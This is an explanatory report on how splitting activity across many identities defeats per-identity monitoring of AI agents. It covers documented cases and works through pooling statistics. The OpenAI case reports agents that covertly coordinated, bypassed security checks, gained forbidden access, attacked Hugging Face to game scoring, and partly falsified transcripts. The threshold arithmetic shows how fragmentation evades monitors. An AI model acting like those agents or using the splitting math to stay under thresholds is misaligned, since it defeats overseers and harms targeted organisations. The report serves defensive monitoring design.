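# Identity Fragmentation and the Monitoring of AI Agents

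## Why monitoring one identity at a time can miss a split activity

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, acts through tools such as a browser or a database, checks the result and repeats until the task is done. Companies that run agents log what the agents do and use monitors to check the logs for misuse, stolen passwords and agents that have gone wrong. Before a monitor can assess any activity, it has to file that activity under a label, called an *identity*, such as a user account, a login session, an access key or an agent's name.

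*Per-identity monitoring* compares each identity's activity with a threshold or baseline, separately from the others. It works well when each actor has one identity, but badly under *identity fragmentation*, where one activity is spread over many identities, so no single identity looks unusual. People did this deliberately long before AI agents existed. In a Sybil attack, one actor presents itself to a system as many independent participants. In structuring, a bank customer splits a transaction to avoid a report that the whole would trigger. With AI agents, fragmentation can also happen unintentionally, because the software that runs them routinely assigns new identities.

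### How a per-identity monitor decides

The simplest monitor uses a fixed limit. *Microsoft 365 Mass download by a single user* (2021), a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, flags any single user who downloads more than 50 times within a minute. Microsoft offers customers a similar per-user policy for mass downloads.

A fixed spending limit doesn't account for how much normal spending varies between people and between agents. Lu, Johnson and Kumar, in *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, describe how the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare addressed this in its tool for tracking what companies spend on AI models. A $500 jump may be normal for a heavy user, but a limit high enough to allow it would miss a $50 session from an agent whose sessions always cost $5. The tool therefore compares each session with the account's own last 30 days.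 It looks for sessions that cost more than twice the account's 95th percentile, the amount that only one session in twenty exceeds. To trigger an alert, a session must also be among the most expensive 1% across the whole organisation, a threshold of about $200 in Cloudflare's own traffic. Without this second condition, someone whose sessions normally cost a few cents could set off an alert by spending a dollar.

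Microsoft applies the same idea to agents. Its ID Protection service works out a baseline for an agent's normal activity and marks the agent as risky if, for example, it signs in far more often than usual or goes to resources it does not usually touch. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes another of the company's products, which scores each activity from 0 to 10 by how abnormal it is given the past behaviour of the user and the user's peers. The peers help to set the norm, but the score still belongs to one user's activity and does not add the peers' activity to it.

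A monitor can also judge without counting, by using a language model to read an agent's transcript and score how suspicious it is. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a version that scores from 0 to 1 in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Such a monitor can catch a plainly harmful request however small it is. But it reads one *context* at a time, meaning the instructions, conversation and tool results that one agent has to work with. Some objectives, as Brown and colleagues point out, become identifiable only after someone has collected several related contexts, so getting better at reading a single context will not reveal them.

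Suppose a hospital lets each identity read at most 100 sensitive records a day, and one day 50 identities read 80 records each. The monitor raises no alert because each identity is under the limit, but together they have read 4,000 records, forty times what any one of them may read. To hold all 50 to a combined total of 100, the hospital would have to limit each identity to two records a day, which is too few for anyone to work. Comparing each identity with its own baseline would also miss the activity if each one normally reads 80 records a day, and an identity created that morning has no history to use as a baseline.

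The obvious remedy is *aggregation*, which means adding up activity from several identities before applying the threshold, but this requires knowing which identities to combine. Fifty nurses on a busy day might also read 80 records each, giving the hospital the same daily counts as the split activity, so no single identity's count can show whether the 50 belong together.

### One deployment, many identities

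Several identities are involved when a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a fault in a company's billing software. The developer has an *account* with the provider. Starting work opens a *session*, one run of conversation and action with its own number in the log. When the agent needs the company's code or a test database, it presents a *credential*, a key or token that shows what it may use. The developer or their employer is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who is responsible for it.

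The agent delegates parts of the job to other agents. It is now an *orchestrator*, an agent or program that divides a task among others and combines their results, and the agents it starts are *subagents*. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, delegating a side task keeps the main conversation from filling with search results and file contents that nobody will need again. Each subagent therefore works in its own context, with its own instructions and permissions, and returns only a summary. Claude Code also has agent teams, in which one session leads several others, each with its own context.

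One request from a person who isn't trying to hide anything may leave behind an account, several sessions, one or two credentials and a few subagents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government that drew on conversations with companies, found that deliberate coordination among agents was still rare in mid-2026. It names coding as an exception, because orchestrators there already start worker agents to handle subtasks in parallel.

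The records contain much of what a monitor would need to reassemble the request. Anthropic lets companies export logs in which each event can include a session number, an organisation number and an identifier for the prompt that triggered it. In a scripted workflow, the agents that the script starts, and any agents they start, share a run number. Detailed tracing, which is off by default, nests a subagent's actions under those of its parent, so that, as Anthropic puts it, "the full delegation chain appears as one trace". A *delegation chain* is the record of who authorised whom, from the principal down to the subagent that acts.

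A principal may have many identities, but it can also share one with others that a monitor should tell apart. The subagent name in Claude Code's cost records gives only the subagent's type, so ten subagents of one type appear under the same name. When colleagues call on Claude from a shared chat channel, it works under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to find out who asked. An engineer at the freight company Flexport, quoted by Lu and colleagues, had the same problem with shared access keys.

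Two systems can also group the same work differently. Anthropic counts a subagent's requests toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, but a safety monitor that reads one context at a time does not combine their activity. The monitor may not receive every context, either. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers do not disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor. The paper proposes that outside evaluators check whether that monitoring covers subagent calls, and whether the rules for sorting traffic send the riskiest activity to a weaker monitor.

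### Who intends the whole, and who could put it together

Different arrangements can produce fifty unremarkable counts. Three of these arrangements need separate treatment, because a defence that works in one may be useless in another.

The most familiar case is one person with many accounts. The person intends and knows about all of the activity, while the agents working in each account may have information about only their own part. A *campaign* is all the activity that serves one objective, whichever identities carry it out. If every account is with the same provider, that provider has all the evidence and can attempt *linking*, which means inferring that two or more identities belong to the same actor. The provider has to infer this because the person will not disclose it. If the inference is wrong, the provider blames an innocent customer for a stranger's activity. If the accounts are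 spread over several providers, none of them has the whole record.

Suppose an orchestrator has one subagent fetch a table of staff names and desk numbers, and another fetch a table of desk numbers and dates of medical leave. Neither table shows who was ill, but joining them gives the orchestrator a list of the staff who were. The principal may have wanted that list, or may have asked only for a report on how the office uses its desks, and the orchestrator made the list along the way. Either way, the list is in the orchestrator's context and in neither subagent's. Reid and colleagues call the underlying condition "distributed multi-agent state", in which the execution and reasoning of a task are spread over several agents' contexts and no single record contains all of it.

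Linking should be much easier here because a company that runs both the orchestrator and the subagents can look up which subagents belong to which orchestrator, if it kept the records. Identity tokens for agents, which can name the principal an agent serves, are meant to make this lookup reliable. The lookup fails when the orchestrator runs somewhere the monitor cannot reach, as in Brown and colleagues' experiment. Their monitor received only the subagents' contexts, which were spread over different user accounts, so the experiment combines the problem of an unseen orchestrator with that of multiple accounts.

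Separate agents with separate principals can also begin to act together although nobody told them to. The standard worry is about prices, as when several shops each give an agent the job of maximising profit in the same online marketplace. When one agent cuts its price, the others match it, and when one raises its price, the others tend to follow. Prices settle above the competitive level without the agents exchanging any messages. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, and the finding concerns margins rather than the algorithms' internal workings, but it suggests that the mechanism is more than hypothetical.

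In such a case, no one intends the overall pattern, and each shop sees only its own agent. Linking the identities does not help either, because even a perfect method would show that they belong to different actors. Only the marketplace receives every shop's prices, so it is the natural place to look for the pattern. Reid and colleagues call the shops' position a "population-scale monitoring gap".

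A single company can create the same gap in its own monitoring. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical customer-service operation with 45 agents in three groups of 15: general support, technical support, and billing and subscriptions. Each group's records go to a separate monitoring system under a separate team. The company has all the evidence but never combines it, so every agent can look normal to the team that watches it while the fleet as a whole is going wrong.

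### How to tell whether a monitor is any good

*Recall* is the share of real campaigns that a monitor catches, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless activity that it wrongly flags. Raising recall tends to raise the false positive rate too. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, because it also flags all harmless activity.

Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, which is a generous standard for split activity. If a campaign runs over 50 accounts and the monitor stops one request in one of them, the campaign counts fully toward recall, even though the other 49 accounts may still be active. They also measure how many turns the attacker gets before the first refusal, which partly makes up for this.

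The third quantity is the *base rate*, the share of all activity that is harmful. It is a property of the traffic, not the monitor, and it is usually tiny. One of the traffic mixes that Brown and colleagues used contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. They report that their ordinary monitor, which reads one context at a time, catches essentially all attacks that stay within a single context at a false positive rate of 0.05 per session. At that rate, the monitor would flag 1,360 harmless conversations in this mix along with the 272 harmful ones, so five flags in six would be false. If only 100 sessions in a million were harmful, the same rate would give about 500 false alarms for every real one. Either someone has to investigate those alarms or customers have to accept having harmless requests refused.

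Making every per-identity monitor more sensitive is not enough to deal with split activity, because each piece of a campaign is weak evidence on its own. A threshold low enough to catch the pieces will also flag a great many people doing their jobs.

### The unit of monitoring

The *unit of monitoring* is the entity whose activity a monitor combines before assessing it. In the hospital example, the unit was a single identity, and the monitor detected nothing wrong. The unit could have been larger, such as the session with all its subagents, the account, the principal, the workflow run, or everyone using the system that day. A *cross-account monitor* keeps evidence from many accounts and assesses related activity together, so its unit can be a group of accounts that it has assembled itself, possibly incorrectly. Brown and colleagues call theirs a stateful monitor.

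The right threshold depends on the unit being monitored, meaning the group of identities whose activity is added together. A limit of 100 records a day may be sensible for one nurse but far too low for a ward of 50. A monitor can miss split activity if the unit is too small. Making the unit too large mixes the activity of unrelated people, which raises the baseline and makes unusual activity harder to detect. It may also require a provider to gather more information about its customers than they would accept. The same unit may not work for a person with 50 accounts, an orchestrator with 50 subagents, and 50 shops whose pricing agents have gradually come to move prices together.

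## Documented cases in which the pattern showed only across identities

Four incidents that became public between November 2025 and August 2026 involved activity spread over many identities. In three of them, people arranged for the identities. In the fourth, AI agents began working together without being asked. Most of the evidence comes from companies describing what happened on their own systems. They can report only what they noticed, so these cases don't show how often such activity goes unnoticed.

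### An attack divided into ordinary-looking tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

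The operators had built a system that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs for Claude subagents. Anthropic wrote that each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Security firms ask for much the same work when they test a client's defences, and the operators claimed to work for such firms. A monitor reading only one subagent's context would have found both the job and the customer plausible.

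It is less clear whether any single Claude context contained the whole plan. Anthropic says that Claude broke the attack into tasks, but also that the operators' software kept track of the attack and combined results from different sessions. If Claude divided the attack, a monitor that read the orchestrator's context would have had a much better chance of detecting it than one that read only the subagents' contexts. If the operators' software did, Anthropic was in the same position as the monitor in Brown and colleagues' experiment, which received the pieces but never the orchestrator's context.

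Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Dividing the work had disguised its purpose but had not reduced its volume, which peaked at several requests a second. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It does not say how many accounts there were or what connected them, so the first alarm may have come from one unusually busy account. It also does not publish the evidence that a state was behind the group. Anthropic can see only the use of Claude, so its report would omit anything the operators did with other companies' models.

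### Thousands of accounts behind three laboratories

*Distillation* means training a weaker AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

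That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, over a period Anthropic does not specify. A busy customer could send that many for ordinary reasons. The number varied widely, however. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so each must have handled more than 3,000 exchanges on average.

The content of a single request was no more revealing. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many companies might want that, but the request became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow capability.

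Anthropic had to establish both that the accounts belonged together and who was using them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and were active at coordinated times, which suggests a single operator but does not identify it. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and, in some cases, had reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

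Some of this evidence, taken alone, has innocent explanations. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek spread out its requests to get more of them through, to make its access more reliable, and to avoid detection. A large legitimate customer might do the same for the first two reasons. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. So many accounts switching at once looks like coordination, but ordinary customers also try new models when they come out.

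The laboratories went through resellers partly because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. A single account was therefore a poor unit of monitoring, because it held only a small part of the distillation activity and mixed it with unrelated requests.

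Anthropic says that it attributed each campaign with high confidence, but outsiders cannot check this because it has published only a description of the evidence. It competes with the three laboratories it accuses and uses the same post to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips, though neither fact makes the accusation wrong. Outsiders also cannot tell how many of the 24,000 accounts Anthropic might have linked by mistake, or how many other campaigns it missed. It did find DeepSeek's campaign, which accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, and this is some evidence that a campaign need not be enormous to be detected.

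### One and a half million agents with 17,000 owners

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. In early 2026 it advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then discovered that anyone could read Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents for each owner.

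An individual agent on Moltbook had a name, a score, some followers and perhaps some posts, none of which was unusual. Profiles displayed Twitter handles, so a visitor might have been able to trace a particular agent to a person, but only the database showed how many owners there were in total. Moltbook advertised the number of agents, although it could have counted the people behind them from its existing table of owners, without having to infer which agents belonged together.

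Moltbook did not limit how fast someone could register agents, and it did not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a simple script. The number of agents was therefore a very poor measure of the number of independent participants. Agents could vote, so an owner with 88 agents potentially had 88 votes. Using those votes to make a post seem popular would be a Sybil attack, although Wiz does not report that anyone did this.

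The average of 88 agents per owner may also mislead, because a few owners could have registered most of the agents while everyone else had one or two. The 17,000 are owner accounts, and one person could have held several. Wiz concludes that the network was largely humans operating fleets of bots. The database supports the idea of fleets, but the ownership figures do not show how many posts came from language models, scripts or people typing. The posts are not reliable evidence either, because anyone could edit existing posts until Moltbook fixed the fault.

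### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software by giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting particular security flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began leaving one another messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of messages and files at over 70,000. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let the three work on its premises for six days.

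OpenAI was the principal of every agent, but nobody there intended the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents had a task that was impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks had similar reasons to look for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked.

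The 1,200 agents produced 70,000 messages and files over several days, or about 60 each, so a monitor that only counted each agent's messages would have had little evidence of a problem. Unlike in the other cases, however, many of the agents looked suspicious individually, because they often wrote in their reasoning that they were doing something outside their task. OpenAI has monitors that read such reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had tuned its monitors to this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, though, so the system it had in July might have done worse. Even so, a monitor reading one agent at a time would probably have caught some of this behaviour, but it would not have shown that hundreds of agents were sharing discoveries and dividing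 up the work.

OpenAI received a warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and some instances of forbidden internet access. Another came on 27 June, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported.

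The shared service failed on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later. OpenAI's staff faced a version of the problem that defeats per-identity monitoring, because different people handled several pieces of evidence about the same behaviour as separate events.

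Connecting the agents to the attack took records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, another alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. A day later, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had also found the outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. By then, Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026).

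Identifying the agents that had worked together took a separate search. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It later searched for agents that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts, about four times as many. The investigators could then match messages to the agents that had written and read them.

This also revealed an agent that acted something like an orchestrator. It had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. OpenAI had not started this agent as an orchestrator, so a delegation chain that recorded only official assignments would have shown 30 unrelated agents. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for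 the shared service, so filing activity by credential would have grouped separate workloads together.

Agents had partly falsified about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though only in small ways that the investigators could detect. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their inquiry covered events only up to 13 July, whereas OpenAI's account continues to 19 July, when agents gained control of part of the company's research infrastructure.

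### How the cases fit the three situations

Distillation is the clearest example of one actor with many accounts. The laboratories intended the accounts' combined activity, and Anthropic had most of the evidence but had to infer which accounts belonged together. Owners on Moltbook also had many identities each, but Moltbook could look up who owned each one. Someone outside the company would have found it much harder to link identities to their owners.

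The espionage campaign used many accounts, along with an orchestrator and its subagents. The people behind it planned the whole operation and gave each subagent only a part. If Anthropic had linked the accounts, it would have learned that one customer was behind them, but it would still have had to put the tasks together to see that the customer was not testing anyone's security.

The Hugging Face incident is hard to classify. The agents began acting together without instructions, like the pricing agents of competing shops, but they all had the same principal. OpenAI had to notice that the agents were communicating, but it did not have to work out who owned them, because it could look up every agent it had started. None of the four cases documents agents with separate principals drifting into harmful coordination.

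### Whether AI systems split their own activity to avoid a monitor

These cases do not establish that any AI system has, on its own initiative, split its activity to stay under a monitor's threshold. In the espionage, distillation and Moltbook cases, people were responsible for the many identities. The Hugging Face agents did organise themselves, but the evidence suggests they did so to pool what they knew and beat a test, not to stay under a threshold. OpenAI believes their habit of communicating came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

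The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. In the examples Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent was usually trying to get around a check that blocked its next step, which is different from giving some of its work to other agents to keep its own total low. The investigators found little reasoning about avoiding detection by people.

One agent came closer when it considered keeping a method off the message board, apparently because heavy use by other agents might prompt someone to fix the weakness. If so, it took into account that a group attracts more attention than an individual. But its plan would have kept the other agents away rather than spread the activity among them. Wijk and colleagues thought the agent's meaning was uncertain, and warn that their searches could have missed stronger examples of concealment.

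Reid and colleagues likewise distinguish between agents that coordinate secretly to evade monitoring and groups of agents that gain abilities nobody approved. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for concern about unapproved abilities but weak evidence for concern about secret coordination.

When hundreds of agents each do a small part of something harmful, the logs might look the same whether they divided the work only to get it done or to stay under a detection threshold. The motive still matters for what a defender should do next. Lowering the threshold will catch more of the agents that weren't trying to avoid it, but those that were may respond by dividing the work further.

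## The statistics of splitting and pooling

Splitting an activity among more identities weakens the evidence about each identity much faster than it weakens the evidence about the whole group. How much faster depends on what the monitor adds up and can be calculated with a simple model.

Suppose an online archive has a million identities. The number of records each identity reads per day varies around its own average with a standard deviation s of 20, so the count is within 20 of the average on about two days in three. A monitor can measure how unusual a count is with a *score*, the excess over the average divided by s. If somebody reads 1,000 extra records in one day under a single identity, that identity scores 50. Few monitors would miss it, since an ordinary identity reaches a score of 3 only about once in 740 days.

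### Three ways to add up the same reads

Suppose the person spreads T extra reads evenly over N identities. Each identity gains T/N reads, so a monitor that tests identities separately gets an average score of T/(Ns) for each. With 1,000 extra reads over 100 identities, each identity gains ten reads and scores 0.5 on average. An innocent identity scores at least that much on three days in ten.

If the monitor can link the 100 identities, it can add their counts before computing a score, which brings the excess back to 1,000. The ordinary variation grows more slowly than the excess, because one identity's busy day often coincides with another's quiet one. For independent counts the variances add, so the sum of N counts has variance Ns² and standard deviation s√N. Here that is 200, rather than the 2,000 that adding the standard deviations would give, and the group's score is T/(s√N), or 5.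 The score doesn't depend on how the person divided the reads within the group.

A monitor without information about the groups could add up the reads from all M identities in the archive. The score is then T/(s√M), which does not contain N, so further splitting does not change it. But the total for a million identities has a standard deviation of 20,000, so 1,000 extra reads score only 0.05.

With an alarm at a score of 3, the three methods tolerate very different totals:

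| What the monitor adds up | Score | Score for T = 1,000, N = 100 | Total at which the average score reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | T/(Ns) | 0.5 | 60N, or 6,000 |
| The linked group | T/(s√N) | 5 | 60√N, or 600 |
| All million identities | T/(s√M) | 0.05 | 60,000, whatever N is |

An agent that splits 1,000 extra reads across 17 identities brings its average score below the alarm if each identity is tested separately. If the monitor links the identities and pools their reads, the agent needs 278, which matters a good deal if identities cost money. Chance pushes some scores above the average and others below it, so a few of the hundred separately tested identities would score above 3 well before the extra reads totaled 6,000.

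Waiting also adds evidence. If the person reads 1,000 extra records every day, each score grows by a factor of √D after D days. The separate identities would average a score of 3 after 36 days, provided the same ones stayed in use. The sum over the whole archive would take about ten years to reach that score.

### The square-root law

The √N in the linked pool is well known in *steganography*, the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary files such as photographs. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006) imagines a criminal who splits secret information among many of the pictures on his computer. Police software estimates how much hidden data each picture contains, but it makes enough errors that testing every picture separately would produce many false positives even if he were innocent. The police therefore have to combine the estimates into one verdict on the whole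 collection. Ker found that, at a fixed risk of detection, the amount the criminal can hide grows only with the square root of the number of pictures, so four times as many pictures let him hide twice as much.

The pictures correspond to identities, and the hidden data corresponds to the extra reads. All the pictures came from one computer, so nobody has to infer that they belong together, which gives the police a big advantage over most monitors.

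Ker tested the idea on 14,000 photographs, pooling up to 4,000 at a time. When hidden data took up 0.1% of the total capacity, pooling 100 photographs revealed nothing and pooling 1,000 gave poor results, but reliability rose quickly with larger pools. The square root law also seems to hold inside a single file. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), experiments with three hiding methods and four detection methods closely matched a square-root relationship between an image's size and how much data it could hide.

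The result also depends on how the police combine the estimates. Ker's simplest method counted the pictures with a positive estimate, which ignores the size of each estimate, so a few heavily loaded pictures hardly affect the count. Averaging the estimates avoids this weakness because the average depends only on their total. A third method, which compares how well "hidden data" and "no hidden data" explain all the estimates, looked likely to overtake averaging in very large collections. For the archive, counting the identities that are above their own average is likewise a poor substitute for adding up the reads.

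The law assumes that hidden data is about equally easy to detect in every image. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which some images showed little sign of hidden data and the sender could tell which. The amount hidden then grew with the number of images raised to the power 0.85 rather than 0.5, so a hundred times as many images would hold about fifty times as much data instead of ten. The exponent fell when the sender's detector differed from the defender's. A monitor with accurate counts for most identities and poor ones for the rest could have the same weakness.

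### A million tests a day

If the scores follow a normal distribution, 0.135% of innocent identities exceed a threshold of 3 on any day, which makes about 1,350 false alarms among a million identities. The 100 identities in the example would together add fewer than one alarm a day. An investigator who checked all 1,350 would probably find nothing. Even if one of the 100 had raised an alarm, the investigator would have no reason to connect it with the other 99.

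Raising the threshold to about 4.75 would leave roughly one false alarm a day. But 100 separately tested identities would then reach the alarm at a total of 9,500 extra reads instead of 6,000.

Pooling reduces the number of tests. If the archive's records divide its million identities into 10,000 groups of 100, for example by employer, the monitor has only 10,000 sums to test. A threshold of 3.7 then gives about one false alarm a day, and a group with an average score of 5 would exceed it nine times in ten.

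### Groups with missing members and strangers

A monitor that infers links from payment details, timing or other traces will usually miss some identities and include some innocent ones. If it finds a share f of the N identities and includes b innocent ones, the pool contains fT of the extra reads and fN + b identities, so its score is fT/(s√(fN + b)). If it finds half of the 100 identities and includes 50 innocent ones, the score falls from 5 to 2.5, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

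A pool with half of the real members and no innocent identities would score about 3.5, and so would a pool with all 100 real members and 100 innocent identities. Losing half of the real members therefore lowers the score as much as doubling the pool with innocent identities, which is an argument for linking generously. A pool with all 100 real members could include up to 177 innocent identities before its average score fell below 3.

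But banning the whole pool would punish 177 innocent identities to stop 100 guilty ones. A group that is good enough for detecting a problem may be far too loose for deciding whom to act against.

### When any identities could form the group

A monitor without links between identities might try every possible group of 100. The number of such groups has 443 digits, and some will have very high scores by chance. Even on a day when nothing is wrong, the 100 highest-scoring identities in the archive would have a pooled score of about 40, far above the real group's score of 5.

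Better computers would not solve this problem. *On combinatorial testing problems* (2010) studied how to detect a set of abnormal values among many normal ones and found that whether any test can work depends crucially on the structure of the possible sets. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) gives formulas for the detection limit when the possible sets are a list of separate groups and when they include every set of a given size. Applied to the archive, the formulas give a limit of about 600 extra reads if the person's identities are one of the 10,000 known groups, and about 4,100 if they could be any 100 identities. Below those totals, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss add up to at least one half for any test. So a list of candidate groups lets a monitor detect an activity about one-seventh the size, even with no hint of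 which group is responsible.

### Detecting a problem without finding who caused it

A monitor that cannot group identities can still test whether more of them have high scores than chance would produce. The statistician John Tukey gave the example of a psychologist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing the number of significant results itself. His test subtracts the share expected by chance from the share that are significant, then divides by the standard deviation. The psychologist's results give a statistic of −0.43, whereas a value of 2 or more would have suggested a real effect somewhere.

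Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended Tukey's test, which he had called *higher criticism*. Instead of using only the 5% level, they calculated the score at every significance level α up to some maximum and took the largest. For n tests, the score at each level is

√n × (share significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

With many levels, the monitor does not have to be set in advance to look for either a few very unusual identities or a larger number of slightly unusual ones, but the final score has to be higher to count as evidence. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulated thresholds for a refined version of the score. For 125,000 tests, the threshold is 3.3 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and 4.0 for a 1% chance. It barely rises as the number of tests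 grows.

The same review simulated a million scores, with about 1,000 of them raised by 2. Higher criticism clearly separated these simulations from ones with no raised scores. Chance alone should put 1,350 scores above 3, with a standard deviation of 37. By a rough calculation, the raised scores add about 157, or more than four standard deviations, which is why the method can detect them. Adding up all million scores would give a pooled score of only 2.

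In that simulation, only about one in ten of the roughly 1,500 identities scoring above 3 would have a raised score. Higher criticism can therefore give good evidence that some identities are abnormal without showing which ones.

Abnormal identities can be too rare, or their scores too close to normal, for any test to detect them. Donoho and Jin wrote the share of abnormal identities among n identities as n^(−β) and the increase in their scores as √(2r log n), using natural logarithms. In very large samples, detection is possible when r exceeds β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4, or (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1. Every test fails when r is below this boundary. Higher criticism succeeds whenever r is above it, even if r and β are unknown.

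The 100 identities in the archive make β equal to 2/3, so each would need a score about 2.1 higher than usual. That is 43 extra reads per identity, or 4,300 in total, which is close to the limit of 4,100 from the other formula. The example's ten extra reads per identity are far too few. Looking only for the highest score has the same theoretical limit when abnormal identities are very rare, fewer than about 32 in a million, but does worse when there are more of them. These results hold as n approaches infinity, and Donoho and Jin warn that close to the boundary the necessary sample can be enormous.

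### When counts move together

All of these calculations assume that ordinary activity is independent across identities. If the activity of each pair of identities has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the group's total is s√(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ)) instead of s√N. A correlation of only 0.05 reduces the score for the linked group of 100 from 5 to about 2. As N grows, the noise eventually increases in proportion to N, just as the extra reads do, and pooling more identities stops helping. Subagents' activity is likely to be correlated because one large request can start dozens of them at once.

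Some kinds of dependence do less damage. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* extends the law to files in which each element depends on its neighbours. Strong correlation can make ordinary higher criticism unreliable, according to Donoho and Jin's review, but a monitor can correct for the correlations if they are known, and may even benefit from them.

A small shift that affects every identity is more dangerous. If a deadline makes each of the 100 identities read six more records than usual, each identity's score rises by only 0.3, but the group's rises by 3 and sets off the alarm. For the whole archive, an average increase of 0.06 records per identity would set it off. Ker had the same problem with other kinds of images. On some of them, his software overestimated hidden data by 0.5% of capacity or more, which was tolerable for one picture but caused many false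 positives in the pooled test, because the test can't distinguish a uniform error from a message spread evenly over all the pictures. Calibrating the software on the right kind of images fixed the problem, but the police may not know what kind they have.

Rare but very large errors also weaken pooling. By Ker's formula, the errors in his main experiment were frequent enough that averaging 100 pictures would reduce the noise by a factor of about six rather than ten. The archive would have a similar problem if a few innocent identities occasionally downloaded entire collections.

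A monitor can avoid assuming a normal distribution by comparing today's count with an identity's own history. Donoho and Jin describe a disease-surveillance system that does this for each region, counting how many past values were higher than the latest one. However, the monitor needs roughly two years of an identity's records before it can rate a count as being as unusual as a score of 3, and few AI agents keep the same identity or the same job for that long.

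### Password guessing from thousands of addresses

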